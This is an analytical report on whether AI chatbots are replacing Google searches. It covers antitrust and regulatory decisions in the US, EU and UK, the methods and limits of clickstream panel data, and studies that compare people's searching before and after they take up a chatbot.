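Mehta could reach a decision without measuring how many searches, if any, chatbots had replaced. In the antitrust case against Microsoft two decades earlier, a court had extended its remedies to new technologies that could work in a similar way to the products at issue and had a reasonable possibility of weakening the monopoly. Mehta applied the same reasoning to chatbots, which could answer a broad range of questions, as a search engine does, and had the potential to threaten Google. He acknowledged that prediction was difficult, describing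 the task as gazing into a crystal ball and "[n]ot exactly a judge's forte".

Because of this finding, Mehta's ban on exclusive distribution deals covers the Gemini app as well as Search. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, and Mehta rewrote the definition of a competitor so that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could apply.

AI also helped Google, but it was not the main reason for Mehta's decisions. He refused to order the sale of Chrome because Google hadn't used the browser to impose its illegal restraints. He allowed payments to continue mainly because a ban might harm phone makers, browser developers and their customers. But he also wrote that letting the payments continue was "more palatable" now that investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that could challenge Google. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From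 Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) is therefore only partly right that Google escaped the most severe outcomes because Mehta saw AI as a growing threat to its business.

Mehta issued the final judgment on 5 December 2025, with a six-year term, according to Badini's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. Both sides appealed. Government lawyers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026. The court has not yet ruled.

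The factual record is therefore still the one that closed in May 2025. Since then, ChatGPT has grown to about 1.2 billion weekly users and Google has opened AI Mode to the public. "Not yet close" reasonably described the evidence Mehta had, but it is not evidence about late 2026.

### ChatGPT as a search engine in European law

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that places extra duties on the biggest online services. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the act, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

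The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI declared an average of 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026. If each user counted is a different person, about 35% of people in the EU used ChatGPT in a typical month.

That number is strong evidence of ChatGPT's reach, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate a figure that brought it under stricter rules. It is not evidence that ChatGPT takes searches from Google, and the legal label does not depend on whether it does. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission treats ChatGPT as a search engine partly because it can answer questions, and the law addresses the effects of very large services on the public.

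The Commission has also addressed chatbots under a separate competition law, the Digital Markets Act. A July 2026 decision lets providers of chatbots with search functions apply for access to Google's search data if their chatbots meet that law's definition of a search engine. Like Mehta's data-sharing order, the decision treats chatbots as possible competitors without estimating how many searches they have replaced.

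### How the UK treated AI assistants

On 10 October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator impose rules on how Google behaves. *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (CMA, 2025) was the first such decision under a 2024 law, and it found that Google's market power was substantial and entrenched. More than 90% of online searches in the UK take place on Google, according to *Google search, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation* (Tobitt, 2025).

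A share of that kind can stay the same while chatbots replace many searches. Suppose people make 100 searches, 90 on Google and 10 on its rivals, and chatbots then replace a fifth of each. Google has 72 of the remaining 80 searches, which is still 90%. Unless the total includes chatbot questions, the share only compares Google with Bing and other search engines. The same applies to Mehta's finding that no existing rival had taken market share from Google.

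The CMA's designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but leaves out the Gemini assistant. The CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review because it was uncertain how the market would develop. A question that someone in the UK asks in AI Mode therefore counts as general search, while the same question asked in the Gemini app does not. Anyone measuring search by this boundary would count a move from AI Mode to Gemini as a lost search, even though the user had stayed with Google.

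In its *KGI Comments on SMS Investigation into Google's General Search Services* (2025), submitted during the consultation, the Knight Georgetown Institute expressed concern about treating the Gemini assistant as a regular "user" of Google search. Gemini consults Google's search results before answering some questions, and Michael Schechter of Microsoft testified at the US hearing that Microsoft's chatbot does the same with Bing. If Gemini's requests were counted as searches, a question someone had moved to Gemini could still appear in Google's total. The same would apply to any queries that ChatGPT sends to Google.

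## Clickstream panels: shares of traffic and shared users

A clickstream panel records what the same people do on both Google and ChatGPT, which neither company's logs can show. This is why Gholami and colleagues used browsing records. Most published panel figures use data from Similarweb, a web analytics company, or Datos, a clickstream company that Semrush owns. In these data, chatbots are anywhere from 4% to 56% of the size of search, depending on what the analyst counts.

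### How a panel turns browsing into statistics

A panel company recruits people who agree to let it record their browsing, typically by installing a browser extension or a free app. Datos's panel has tens of millions of desktop users, and Semrush used a panel of 200 million for its study of ChatGPT. A large panel isn't necessarily representative, because members choose to join, and people who accept tracking may use the web differently from people who refuse it. Similarweb also uses visitor data that websites share with it directly, according to *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

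The software then logs the address of each page a member opens. The address of a Google results page contains the words the person typed, so analysts can count searches and sort them by length or intent. The address of a ChatGPT conversation contains only an identifying code, so a company that wants the prompts has to collect more than addresses.

Next, the company removes background requests. Opening one news article makes the browser fetch dozens of images, advertisements and tracking files, and Google's search box requests suggestions as the person types. Counting all of these would make one search look like ten. But ChatGPT also sends each new prompt as a background request while the same page stays open, so a panel that keeps only page openings will record a conversation of ten prompts as one visit.

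Finally, the company weights the panel to match the population. Suppose people under 35 make up 70% of a panel but only 50% of the population, and 40% of the younger panel members use a chatbot, compared with 15% of the older ones. The raw figure is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 15% = 32.5%. Weighting each age group by its share of the population lowers the figure to 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 15% = 27.5%. This corrects only for characteristics the company knows about. If people who accept tracking are more interested in new technology than others of the same age, 27.5% is still too high.

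A few heavy users can distort a panel even after weighting. *We Analyzed 118,000 ChatGPT Prompts from 12,000+ Users to Answer* (Fishkin, 2026) used a newer kind of panel, from a company called Verso, whose members connect their ChatGPT accounts so that analysts can see their prompts. Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the audience research company SparkToro, left out 131 people who averaged more than 33 prompts a month, because that 1% of users had produced 21% of the volume. The cutoff is surprisingly low, since OpenAI's totals for July 2025 imply that the average weekly user sent more than 100 prompts a month. The 12,321 people in the Verso data sent about one. Either the data include only a small part of their conversations, or they use ChatGPT far less than most users do. The panel is useful for studying what people ask about but not how much they ask.

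### What panels miss

Phone apps are the largest gap in the panels' coverage. *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, a study by the search-marketing agency Graphite, estimates that 83% of chatbot use worldwide, and 75% in the United States, takes place in mobile apps. Datos covers only desktop computers, so it misses that use. It also misses two-thirds of searches, by Fishkin's estimate. If both US estimates are right, a desktop panel captures at most a quarter of chatbot use and about a third of searches, so its ratio of chatbot use to search is at most three-quarters of the true ratio. The error is much larger when an analyst compares ChatGPT's website with all web searches, including those on phones. Graphite calculates that such comparisons understate chatbot use by a factor of four to five.

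Panels probably capture little of what people do at work, since employers often control what staff can install. They also miss requests that software sends directly to a model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The API brings in about 45% of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). Much API use is automated work that never resembled searching, but some of it replaces searches, as when a programmer's editor explains an error message that the programmer would once have pasted into Google. A panel could record the drop in the programmer's Google searches without recording any chatbot visit that explains it.

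Assistants inside other apps are missing too. Meta AI, which people use within WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, had 1.2 billion monthly users by March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top*.

Panels are better at measuring reach than volume, because a single visit is enough to count someone as a user. The OECD.AI analysis used Similarweb data to estimate that 27% of people in 37 countries visited ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on the web in an average month in late 2025. Eurostat's survey found that just under 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months, and Microsoft's estimate, based on its own usage data, was 30%. Across countries, the Similarweb figures correlate at 0.63 with Eurostat's and 0.78 with Microsoft's. That is decent agreement given the different definitions, but it doesn't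 validate estimates of volume, since someone who opens ChatGPT's website once a month and its app ten times a day counts as one visitor.

### Shares of desktop activity

Fishkin published an early panel estimate in November 2024 that put ChatGPT at 4.33% of search activity, compared with 83.54% for Google and 1.97% for Bing. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT's Search Marketing Share vs Google* (2024) lists the assumptions behind it: that every prompt is a search, that web traffic without apps is a close enough approximation, and that data from Similarweb and Datos can be mixed. The data come from October 2024, before ChatGPT's full search feature was generally available, so the figure is useful as an early baseline but not as a measure of ChatGPT's current share.

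Datos and SparkToro publish a quarterly report on desktop browsing. AI tools made up 0.77% of US desktop activity in December 2025, up from 0.42% a year earlier, according to PPC Land (2026). EMARKETER's *Google is keeping more search traffic in its own ecosystem* put their share of webpage visits at 1.83% in the second quarter of 2026.

Both figures are shares of all desktop browser activity, including email, shopping and watching videos. Search engines accounted for only 10.52% of that activity in the second quarter of 2026, so a headline that AI tools have "under 2%" makes them sound much smaller relative to Google than they are.

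The 0.77% and the 1.83% also come from series that don't match. For the first quarter of 2026, PPC Land gives a share of 0.93% for March and 1.65% for the whole quarter. A quarter's share can't be higher than the share in its highest month, so unless AI use was far higher in January or February than in March, the two series must measure different things. The quarterly series rose only from 1.65% to 1.83% between the first and second quarters, and by about 25% in the year to early 2026. Comparing December's 0.77% with the latest 1.83% would wrongly suggest that AI use had more than doubled in half a year.

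Visits are also a poor measure of how many questions people ask. SparkToro's *New Research*, from March 2026, found that only about half of ChatGPT's monthly desktop visitors entered a prompt. Datos's chief executive explained that many come only to read a conversation someone else shared. By contrast, almost everyone who visits Google runs a search.

The same study also counted searches and prompts instead of visits. Fishkin picked 41 sites where people search, including shops and social networks as well as search engines, and Datos counted the searches US desktop users made on each in the last quarter of 2025. Google had 73.7% of the total, all search engines together had about 80%, and AI tools had 3.2%. Each conversation with a chatbot counted as one search, however many prompts it contained. The count included prompts for writing and coding, as well as navigational searches on Google.

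On this measure Bing was ahead of ChatGPT, the opposite of what Stox concluded from company totals. Much of the disagreement arises because the panel covers desktop computers. This favours Bing, the default search engine on Windows, while most ChatGPT use takes place on phones.

Google's AI Mode shows how much the choice of denominator can matter. It accounted for 0.13% of US desktop visits in the second quarter of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. Search engines receive about a tenth of visits, so this is equivalent to 1.2% of search visits. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that AI Mode made up 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data by October. Growth over the summer and differences between the panels presumably account for the remaining gap between 1.2% and 6.8%.

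### How often ChatGPT searches the web

Semrush estimated that 34.5% of ChatGPT queries triggered a web search in February 2026. According to Goodwin's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google*, the estimate comes from more than a billion lines of US browsing data collected since October 2024. The data cover phones and desktops and include the prompts.

The share was down from 46% in late 2024. In between, according to MediaPost, it ranged from 15% to 66.3%, and OpenAI released many new models during those months. The 34.5% figure therefore reflects ChatGPT's settings in February 2026 as much as its users' needs, and may not hold for the models of late 2026.

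Similarweb's data suggest much less web use. In May 2026, 6.8% of US ChatGPT answers contained a link to an outside source, up from around 1% a year earlier. ChatGPT may use the web without showing a link, which could explain part of the gap between Similarweb's and Semrush's figures. The opposite trends are harder to explain, since Similarweb's share rose fivefold in a period when Semrush's mostly fell. OpenAI's claim to a fifth of Google's volume may depend on how often ChatGPT searches the web, so this disagreement makes the claim harder for outsiders to check.

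Semrush also compared prompts with its database of more than 27 billion search keywords. For most of the period, between 65% and 85% of prompts matched none of them. A prompt without a match can still replace a search. In one of Semrush's examples, a manager describes a 12-person remote team that keeps missing deadlines and asks what to change about its weekly meetings. Few people would type all that into Google, but the same manager might once have searched for "how to run a remote team meeting" and read three articles.

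### Visitors to search engines and chatbots

Similarweb's *2026 Generative AI Landscape* report estimates that search engines had an average of 3.3 billion monthly visitors worldwide between June 2025 and May 2026, and AI chatbots had 655 million. According to Salience, a British marketing agency that went through the full report, the figures cover web visitors on desktops and phones. The number of visitors grew by 57% in a year for chatbots and by 2% for search engines.

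Similarweb's figure of 655 million is too low as a count of everyone who uses a chatbot. OpenAI reported more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone in July 2025, and the Similarweb figure leaves out people who use only the app. Leaving them out affects search engines less, since most people reach those through a browser.

Similarweb also estimates that 461 million of ChatGPT's 494 million users used Google between March and May 2026. It reports this overlap as 95%, but the two counts give 93%. The published percentage must be based on slightly different numbers, though the difference is too small to matter.

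### Sessions, including phone apps

Graphite produced the highest of the widely quoted figures by adding app use to Similarweb's web data. It counted 45 billion monthly sessions on five chatbots worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, equal to 56% of visits to six search engines. The ratio for the United States was 34%. Graphite then kept only the 52% of use that OpenAI's research had classed as "asking", which cut the ratios to 28% and 17%. It described these as an upper bound because many such questions would never have gone to a search engine.

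Three features of the method raise the ratio of chatbot use to search. The first is that it counts visits instead of questions. A visit ends after 30 minutes without activity, and a person can make many searches in one visit. Graphite reports 852 billion visits to Google in 2024, when Google handled about 5 trillion searches, or about six per visit. OpenAI's figure of 2.5 billion prompts a day comes to about 75 billion a month, or about two for each of ChatGPT's roughly 40 billion monthly visits. Counting visits therefore makes chatbots look about three times larger, relative to search, than counting questions does.

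Graphite also included chatbots' phone apps but left out search engines' apps, reasoning that few people use them. When Google disputed the testimony about Safari, it named its app as one of the places where Apple users search, so the omission may matter.

Graphite couldn't check the app data, which supply most of the total. For the web data, it compared Similarweb's estimates of search visits to eight sites with the clicks Google recorded for them, and found median correlations of 0.83 worldwide and 0.89 in the United States. A high correlation shows that two series rise and fall together, but not that they are the same size, because a series that is always half the true figure correlates with it perfectly.

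Fishkin publicly disputed the method, according to Search Engine Land's *AI assistants now equal 56% of global search engine volume*. In an update published in November 2026, Graphite estimated that six chatbots had 76 billion sessions in September, up 37% from a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). That growth rate implies about 55 billion sessions in September 2025, but Graphite's first study had estimated around 45 billion since July of that year. The update added DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, but the underlying estimates seem to have changed as well. Graphite also dropped the comparison with search engines because it could no longer make it reliably (Southern, *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, 2026), so the 56% figure applies only to late 2025.

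The table sets out the main panel figures by unit, with chatbot use divided by search use in the last column.

| Data from | Unit | Coverage | Chatbots | Search engines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datos | Webpage visits | US desktop, April–June 2026 | 1.83% of all visits | 10.52% of all visits | 17% |
| Datos | Searches and chatbot conversations | US desktop, 41 sites, October–December 2025 | 3.2% | about 80% | 4% |
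| Similarweb | Monthly visitors | Worldwide, web only, June 2025–May 2026 | 655 million | 3.3 billion | 20% |
| Similarweb, analysed by Graphite | Monthly sessions, including chatbot apps | Worldwide, October–December 2025 | 45 billion | about 80 billion | 56% |

### What the 95% overlap can show

Similarweb treats the overlap as its best evidence that chatbots add to search instead of replacing it. The overlap was 95% in both September 2025 and May 2026, although chatbot use grew a great deal between those months. Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?* argues that if people were replacing Google with ChatGPT, the group that uses only ChatGPT would have grown and the overlap would have shrunk.

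The overlap between chatbot and Google users counts anyone who visited Google even once in the period as a Google user, so it doesn't show whether people are using Google less unless they stop entirely.

A simple model shows how far searching could fall before the overlap changed much. If everyone searches at random moments, at the same average rate of λ searches a month, the chance that a person makes no search in three months is e^(−3λ). That chance reaches 5% only when λ falls to about 1. In this model, people could cut back from 100 searches a month to one, and about 95% of them would still count as Google users. In reality, some people search less than others and would drop out sooner, so the overlap would start to shrink earlier. It would still take a very large fall in searching to reduce it much.

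A 95% overlap between ChatGPT users and search engine users is about what we would expect if ChatGPT users were no different from anyone else. Search engines are used regularly on more than 95% of US desktop devices, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Sparktoro Research*, which covers data to mid-2025.

Similarweb correctly says that the overlap doesn't measure how many searches people have moved to ChatGPT, and that it rules out only the idea that people are abandoning search wholesale. But its article also uses the overlap to dispute a forecast by the research company Gartner that traditional search volume would drop 25% by 2026. Search volume could fall 25% even with a 95% overlap. Southern (2026), in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*, likewise argues that a high overlap and a drop in searches can happen together.

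The article's other argument is based on the fall in ChatGPT's share of visits to AI sites, from about 76% to about 53% in a year, as Gemini, Claude and others grew. Similarweb expects one service to dominate if chatbots are replacing search, but there is no obvious reason why one should. Several airlines together replaced the ocean liner, regardless of how they divided the passengers.

The companies that publish the view that AI adds to search also benefit from it. Similarweb's article ends by promoting its tool for tracking how often brands appear in AI answers, and Semrush sells software to the same marketers. Graphite sells services for both search engines and AI, and its study discloses that its chief executive, who wrote it, gains from arguing that both are "large and growing". These interests don't make the data wrong, and Graphite deserves credit for being open about its interests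 and methods. But a marketer who believes that people use both services has a reason to pay for help with both, so the conclusion that AI adds to search deserves more scrutiny than the data behind it.

Datos's panel is a more direct test because it counts searches per person. Anicca's *The State of Search in 2025* reports that the average US desktop user of Google made 103 searches in October 2025, down from 120.74 a year earlier. That is a 15% fall, though Fishkin described the decline over the year as nearly 20%. Almost nobody had stopped using Google, so a measure like the overlap would have shown no change.

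By early 2026 Fishkin was more optimistic. He called searches per user "the canary in the coalmine" and pointed to "all-time highs in Google usage". Average searches per user rose from 95.3 in December, when searching usually dips, to 102.5 in March 2026, but were still well below the October 2024 level.

Chatbots may not have caused the fall. In the EU and UK, searches per user fell by only 2% to 3%, although a larger share of desktop users there visited ChatGPT. During 2025 that share was 34% to 46%, compared with 25% to 37% in the United States. If ChatGPT were the main cause, searches should have fallen at least as much in Europe. Fishkin suspects the cause is Google's AI answers, which save people a second or third search. That explanation fits the regional difference better, since Google introduced those answers later in much of Europe and did not bring them to France until July 2026.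 Some US searches may also have moved from desktops to phones, which Datos would not count.

Informational queries, the easiest for a chatbot to answer, rose from 59.69% of US desktop searches in the second quarter of 2025 to 65.12% a year later. Informational searches per user can have fallen only if total searches per user fell by more than 8% (1 − 59.69/65.12), and the total seems to have been roughly steady over that year. So the searches most exposed to chatbots did not decline, at least on desktops. They might have grown faster without ChatGPT, but a panel average can't show whether they would have. Research summarised in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* finds that people make fewer searches when they take up a chatbot.

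## Search use before and after people take up a chatbot

An average across a whole panel mixes people who use chatbots with people who don't, so researchers have tracked individuals from before they took up a chatbot until months afterwards. Three teams did this with data from Comscore, an American audience-measurement company, which recorded volunteers' browsing on home computers in the United States. All three found that people searched more in the first weeks after taking up a chatbot. The two teams that followed people for more than 20 weeks found that they then searched less, by 22% in one study and 39% in the other.

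### Later adopters as a comparison group

Suppose Anna starts using ChatGPT in January and Ben starts in July. In December Anna made 40 searches a week and Ben made 30. By June Anna makes 34 and Ben makes 28. Anna's searches have fallen by 6 a week, but Ben, who has no chatbot yet, also makes 2 fewer, perhaps because people look up less in summer. So Anna would probably have gone from 40 to 38 without ChatGPT. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is the difference between the two changes:

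(34 − 40) − (28 − 30) = −4 searches a week.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that Anna's and Ben's searches would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT, even if one of them searches more often than the other. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. If Anna also finished a degree in June, Ben's searches are a poor guide to how Anna's would have changed, and the −4 includes the effect of graduating.

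Economists call a study design staggered when people start at different times. Once someone takes up ChatGPT in July, their searches no longer show what happens without it, so the comparison has to use people who haven't started yet, such as those who start in October. Researchers make this comparison for each group that started in the same week, line up the results by weeks since starting, and average them. The comparison group shrinks as more people start, so the estimates for many months after adoption are the least precise.

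Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) applied this design to browsing in 2022 and 2023 in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, the study that UCLA Anderson Review summarised. They left out people who never took up a chatbot, since those people may differ from adopters in ways that change over time. Adopters made 32.7 searches a week before they took up a chatbot, compared with 7.9 for the average member of the panel of 74,940 active users.

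All three teams counted people as adopters if they used a chatbot three weeks in a row, and dated adoption to the first of those weeks. This rule excludes most people who try a chatbot. In the panel that Shi and colleagues used, 9,481 households opened ChatGPT at some point in ten months, but only 1,361 used it for three consecutive weeks. The results therefore describe people who regularly use a chatbot on a home computer, and they leave out those people's phone use.

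| | Padilla and colleagues | Gholami and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people adopted | December 2022 to December 2023 | August 2023 to January 2024 | October 2024 to July 2025 |
| Adopters | 2,041 | 4,394 | 1,008 |
| Searches a week in the first weeks | +18.4 (weeks 0–2) | Short rise | +8.8 (weeks 0–3) |
| In the following months | No detectable change (weeks 3–19) | Gradual decline from the peak, imprecise (to week 12) | −5.7 (weeks 4–19) |
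| After about five months | −7.1 (weeks 20–47) | Not covered | −13.8 (weeks 20–30) |

### More searching in the first weeks

In Padilla and colleagues' study, people who took up a chatbot made 56% more searches than usual in their first three weeks of using it. Part of that rise comes from defining an adopter as someone who used a chatbot in three successive weeks, which excludes anyone on holiday during one of them. People who are at their computers also do more of everything else, and adopters' visits to email, shopping and news sites rose by about 23% in the same three weeks. Searches rose by more than twice that proportion, so general activity probably doesn't account for the whole increase.

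The rest could be complementarity, if chatbot answers give people new things to look up. It could also come from a new need, such as a house move, that leads someone to use both ChatGPT and Google at the same time.

Gholami and colleagues favour the view that chatbots complement web search. Searches rose around the time people adopted a chatbot, then declined over the following weeks. Adopters also visited a wider range of websites, an increase that appeared at once and, though it shrank, lasted through the 12 weeks studied. The researchers also compared weeks in which the same person used chatbots more or less. A week with one chatbot visit had about 6.6 more searches and 2.4 more websites than a week with none. People use every tool more in a busy week, and the researchers describe this comparison as descriptive, not causal. They are also cautious about the adoption results, because the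 estimates for weeks 8 to 12 are very noisy.

The range of chatbots the study covered may also have made it less likely to find a fall in search use. In its 2024 data, 15% of chatbot users visited Character.AI, where people mostly talk to invented characters. If the study counted these users as adopters, their conversations there would have replaced few searches.

The more important difference is that Gholami and colleagues stopped at week 12. Padilla and colleagues' own figures show how much this matters. Their adopters made 18.4 extra searches a week for three weeks and then about 0.3 fewer a week until week 19. Over weeks 0 to 12 that averages out at

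(3 × 18.4 − 10 × 0.3) / 13 = +4.0 searches a week.

If the team had ended its study at week 12, it would have reported that taking up a chatbot raises searching by 12%. The same calculation with Shi and colleagues' figures gives a fall of about 1 search a week, or 3%. The true figure for those weeks is probably closer to zero, because the decline built up gradually. So neither of the longer studies would have found a substantial fall by then.

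Gholami and colleagues also used an older form of the calculation, which can compare new adopters with people who adopted earlier. If ChatGPT is still reducing Anna's searches in the autumn, comparing Ben's searches with hers will understate any drop in his. But Padilla and colleagues tried the older form on their own data and got broadly the same results, so the choice of calculation is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

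In both of the longer studies, search use rose at first and later fell within a single group of adopters. Length of follow-up is therefore the most convincing explanation for why the studies' results differ, although they also cover different years and chatbots.

### Less searching after about five months

In Padilla and colleagues' study, people who took up ChatGPT made 7.1 fewer searches a week from week 20 onwards than the comparison group's habits implied, a fall of 21.7%. The size of the fall is quite uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably consistent with the data, runs from almost no change to 14 fewer searches. The estimates from week 35 onwards drift back upwards, but they come from the few people who took up ChatGPT in its first months.

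The average drop of 7 searches is also unlikely to be typical of individual adopters. Before adoption, people made 9 searches or fewer in half of the recorded weeks, but a minority of very heavy searchers raised the weekly average to 32.7. The drop must therefore come largely from people who searched a lot.

In Shi and colleagues' 2025 data, searches fell by 13.8 a week in weeks 20 to 30, or 39% of the earlier level of 35.3. That percentage is nearly twice Padilla and colleagues' figure for 2023, but the two aren't directly comparable. Padilla and colleagues adjusted for changes in visits to email, shopping and news sites, and Shi and colleagues did not. Without that adjustment, the fall in Padilla and colleagues' data is 9.7 searches, or 30%, which is a fairer comparison with the 39%. It is also well within Shi and colleagues' confidence interval of about 13% to 65%.

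The 39% figure is also based on a small group, at most 366 households, because only those that adopted a chatbot early in the study could be observed for 20 weeks or more.

ChatGPT may have become a better substitute for web search over time. Shi and colleagues compared people who adopted it before 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account, with those who adopted it later. In weeks 4 to 19 after adoption, the earlier group made only 0.5 fewer searches a week, while the later group made 14.8 fewer. The earlier group's searches fell by a similar amount (13.7 a week) only in weeks 20 to 30. This fits the idea that access to current information lets a chatbot replace searches sooner.

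But the evidence for that idea is weak. Only 54 of the 642 later adopters were still under observation by week 19. When the researchers included only the later adopters they could follow that far, the gap between the two groups over weeks 0 to 19 shrank from 12.8 searches a week to 7.5, which could be due to chance. One of their tests also suggested that the two groups' searches were already diverging before adoption. They chose their main method for this comparison after trying alternatives, and they call the result exploratory.

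Padilla and colleagues think people take months to search less because they learn gradually which questions a chatbot can answer. People had reason to be wary of the chatbots of 2023, since, as UCLA Anderson Review points out, all of them invented facts freely. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this kind of learning, based on the browsing of 1,344 people who used ChatGPT at least twice in its first six months. In the model, each good or bad answer changes a user's opinion of the tool. The model also allows for what the paper calls a belief trap, in which someone disappointed early on stops using ChatGPT and so never finds out that it could have helped.

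On average, these people used a search engine 15.3 times a day and visited ChatGPT 1.2 times. On the median day they made two searches and didn't open ChatGPT. So even repeat users had moved little of their activity to ChatGPT by May 2023, which fits with Padilla and colleagues finding no fall in search use in the early months. The model can't show whether ChatGPT replaced searches, because it treats every visit as a choice between ChatGPT and a search engine, and leaves out the possibility that someone opened ChatGPT for a task they would never have searched for.

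Comscore doesn't reliably record how many questions people ask a chatbot, so none of these studies yields a displacement rate. They do estimate the searches lost per adopter, which allows a rough check against Google's reports of growing queries. Padilla and colleagues' adopters were 2.7% of the active panel but made about 11% of its searches. If they cut their searching by 22%, the panel's total would fall by about 2.4%. Growth elsewhere could easily have hidden a loss of that size in 2023. Many more people use chatbots now, so the same fall per adopter would reduce the total by a larger percentage today.

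### Which searches people stopped making

Comscore records the words people type into a search engine, so Padilla and colleagues could count several kinds of search separately. The categories overlap because a long search can also be a question. The changes are for week 20 onwards.

| Type of search | Searches a week before adoption | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All searches | 32.7 | −7.1 | −22% |
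| Google only | 17.7 | −5.6 | −31% |
| Containing a question word such as "how" or "why" | 3.8 | −1.3 | −33% |
| Long | 6.6 | −2.5 | −37% |
| One or two words | 5.0 | −1.5 | −29% |
| A website's name plus other words | 1.5 | −0.4 | −27% |
| A website's name alone | 0.8 | −0.2 | −30% (could be zero) |

Long searches and questions fell most, as one would expect if people were taking informational queries to chatbots. Searches such as "reddit best guitar" also became less common. They name a website, but the people making them mainly want advice, which a chatbot can offer.

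Padilla and colleagues estimate that purely navigational searches, such as "reddit", fell by 30%, about the same as other searches. They couldn't distinguish this fall from zero because people made fewer than one such search a week. They conclude that navigational searches did not decline, which would make sense because the chatbots of the time gave no links. But their data are too imprecise to show whether these searches declined.

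They also counted a search as navigational only if it consisted of just the name of one of 2,000 popular websites, which was true of about 2% of searches. In the Google antitrust case, Judge Mehta found that nearly 12% of Google queries were navigational, so this definition probably misses most of them, including any that add a word like "login".

People saw 14.7 search advertisements a week on Google, and this fell by only 1.9, a drop that could be due to chance. This is consistent with the testimony in that case that chatbots had not yet taken many commercial queries.

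### Chatbots and search engines in the same session

Gholami and colleagues recorded the browsing of 308 Chrome users, 187 of whom used a chatbot. These 187 averaged around 20 browsing sessions a week and used a chatbot in only about 8% of them, or one or two sessions a week for a typical user.

That sets a rough limit on how much searching these people could have replaced. At 1.6 chatbot sessions a week, each session would have to replace four or five searches to match the fall of 7.1 that Padilla and colleagues found. A session spent on a long piece of homework could replace that many, but a quick question could not. However, the 187 included occasional users, while Padilla and colleagues counted only people with a chatbot habit.

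Gholami and colleagues take the frequent use of both tools in one session as a sign that chatbots extend searching, but their sessions are too long to show this. A session ended only after 30 minutes of inactivity. Among chatbot users, the median session with a search engine but no chatbot lasted nearly two hours, and sessions with both tools were longer still. In a single session, someone could look up a train time on Google at the start of the evening and ask ChatGPT to explain a tax form at the end, and the tax question might well have replaced a search.

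When people switched from one tool to the other and didn't switch back, 60% of the switches were from the search engine to the chatbot. This fits substitution at least as well as complementary use, because a person who gives up on a page of results and finishes the task in ChatGPT has used both tools but may have avoided two or three further searches.

The sample is also unusual because the researchers recruited mostly through Facebook ads, accepted only Windows users who had recently shopped online, and paid them up to $245. The software started recording in 2025, when many participants already used chatbots, so it did not record how much those people searched before they took up chatbots.

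### People whose needs were already changing

People don't take up a chatbot at random. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of someone who loses a job, uses ChatGPT to draft cover letters, and also spends more time looking for work and studying online. The extra browsing comes from losing the job, but in a before-and-after comparison it would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

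This objection easily explains the rise in the first weeks. It can also explain the later fall, but only if people's needs were already high before they adopted. For example, a student might start using ChatGPT in January, halfway through a year of coursework, and finish the course in June. Their searches would drop about 20 weeks after adoption, whether or not ChatGPT had replaced any. Comparing students with later adopters removes this effect only if the later adopters include a similar share of students finishing at the same time.

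One of Padilla and colleagues' results gives this explanation some support. After week 20, adopters' visits to learning management systems, such as Canvas, fell by 37%. Students use these sites to collect and hand in their work, which they can't do through ChatGPT, so some adopters may have visited less because they had finished their courses. The researchers suggest instead that students with a chatbot may take fewer practice quizzes, download fewer notes or finish assignments faster, which is also plausible. The estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter.

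The researchers' most common check was whether the groups were already diverging before adoption. If people's needs had started to build up some weeks before they first used a chatbot, their searches should have risen relative to those of later adopters. Shi and colleagues found no clear sign of this among adopters as a whole, nor did Padilla and colleagues. These tests would catch a large build-up but could miss a modest one, because the small samples that make the main estimates imprecise also weaken the tests. They also can't detect a change that begins in the same week as the chatbot use, such as a new job.

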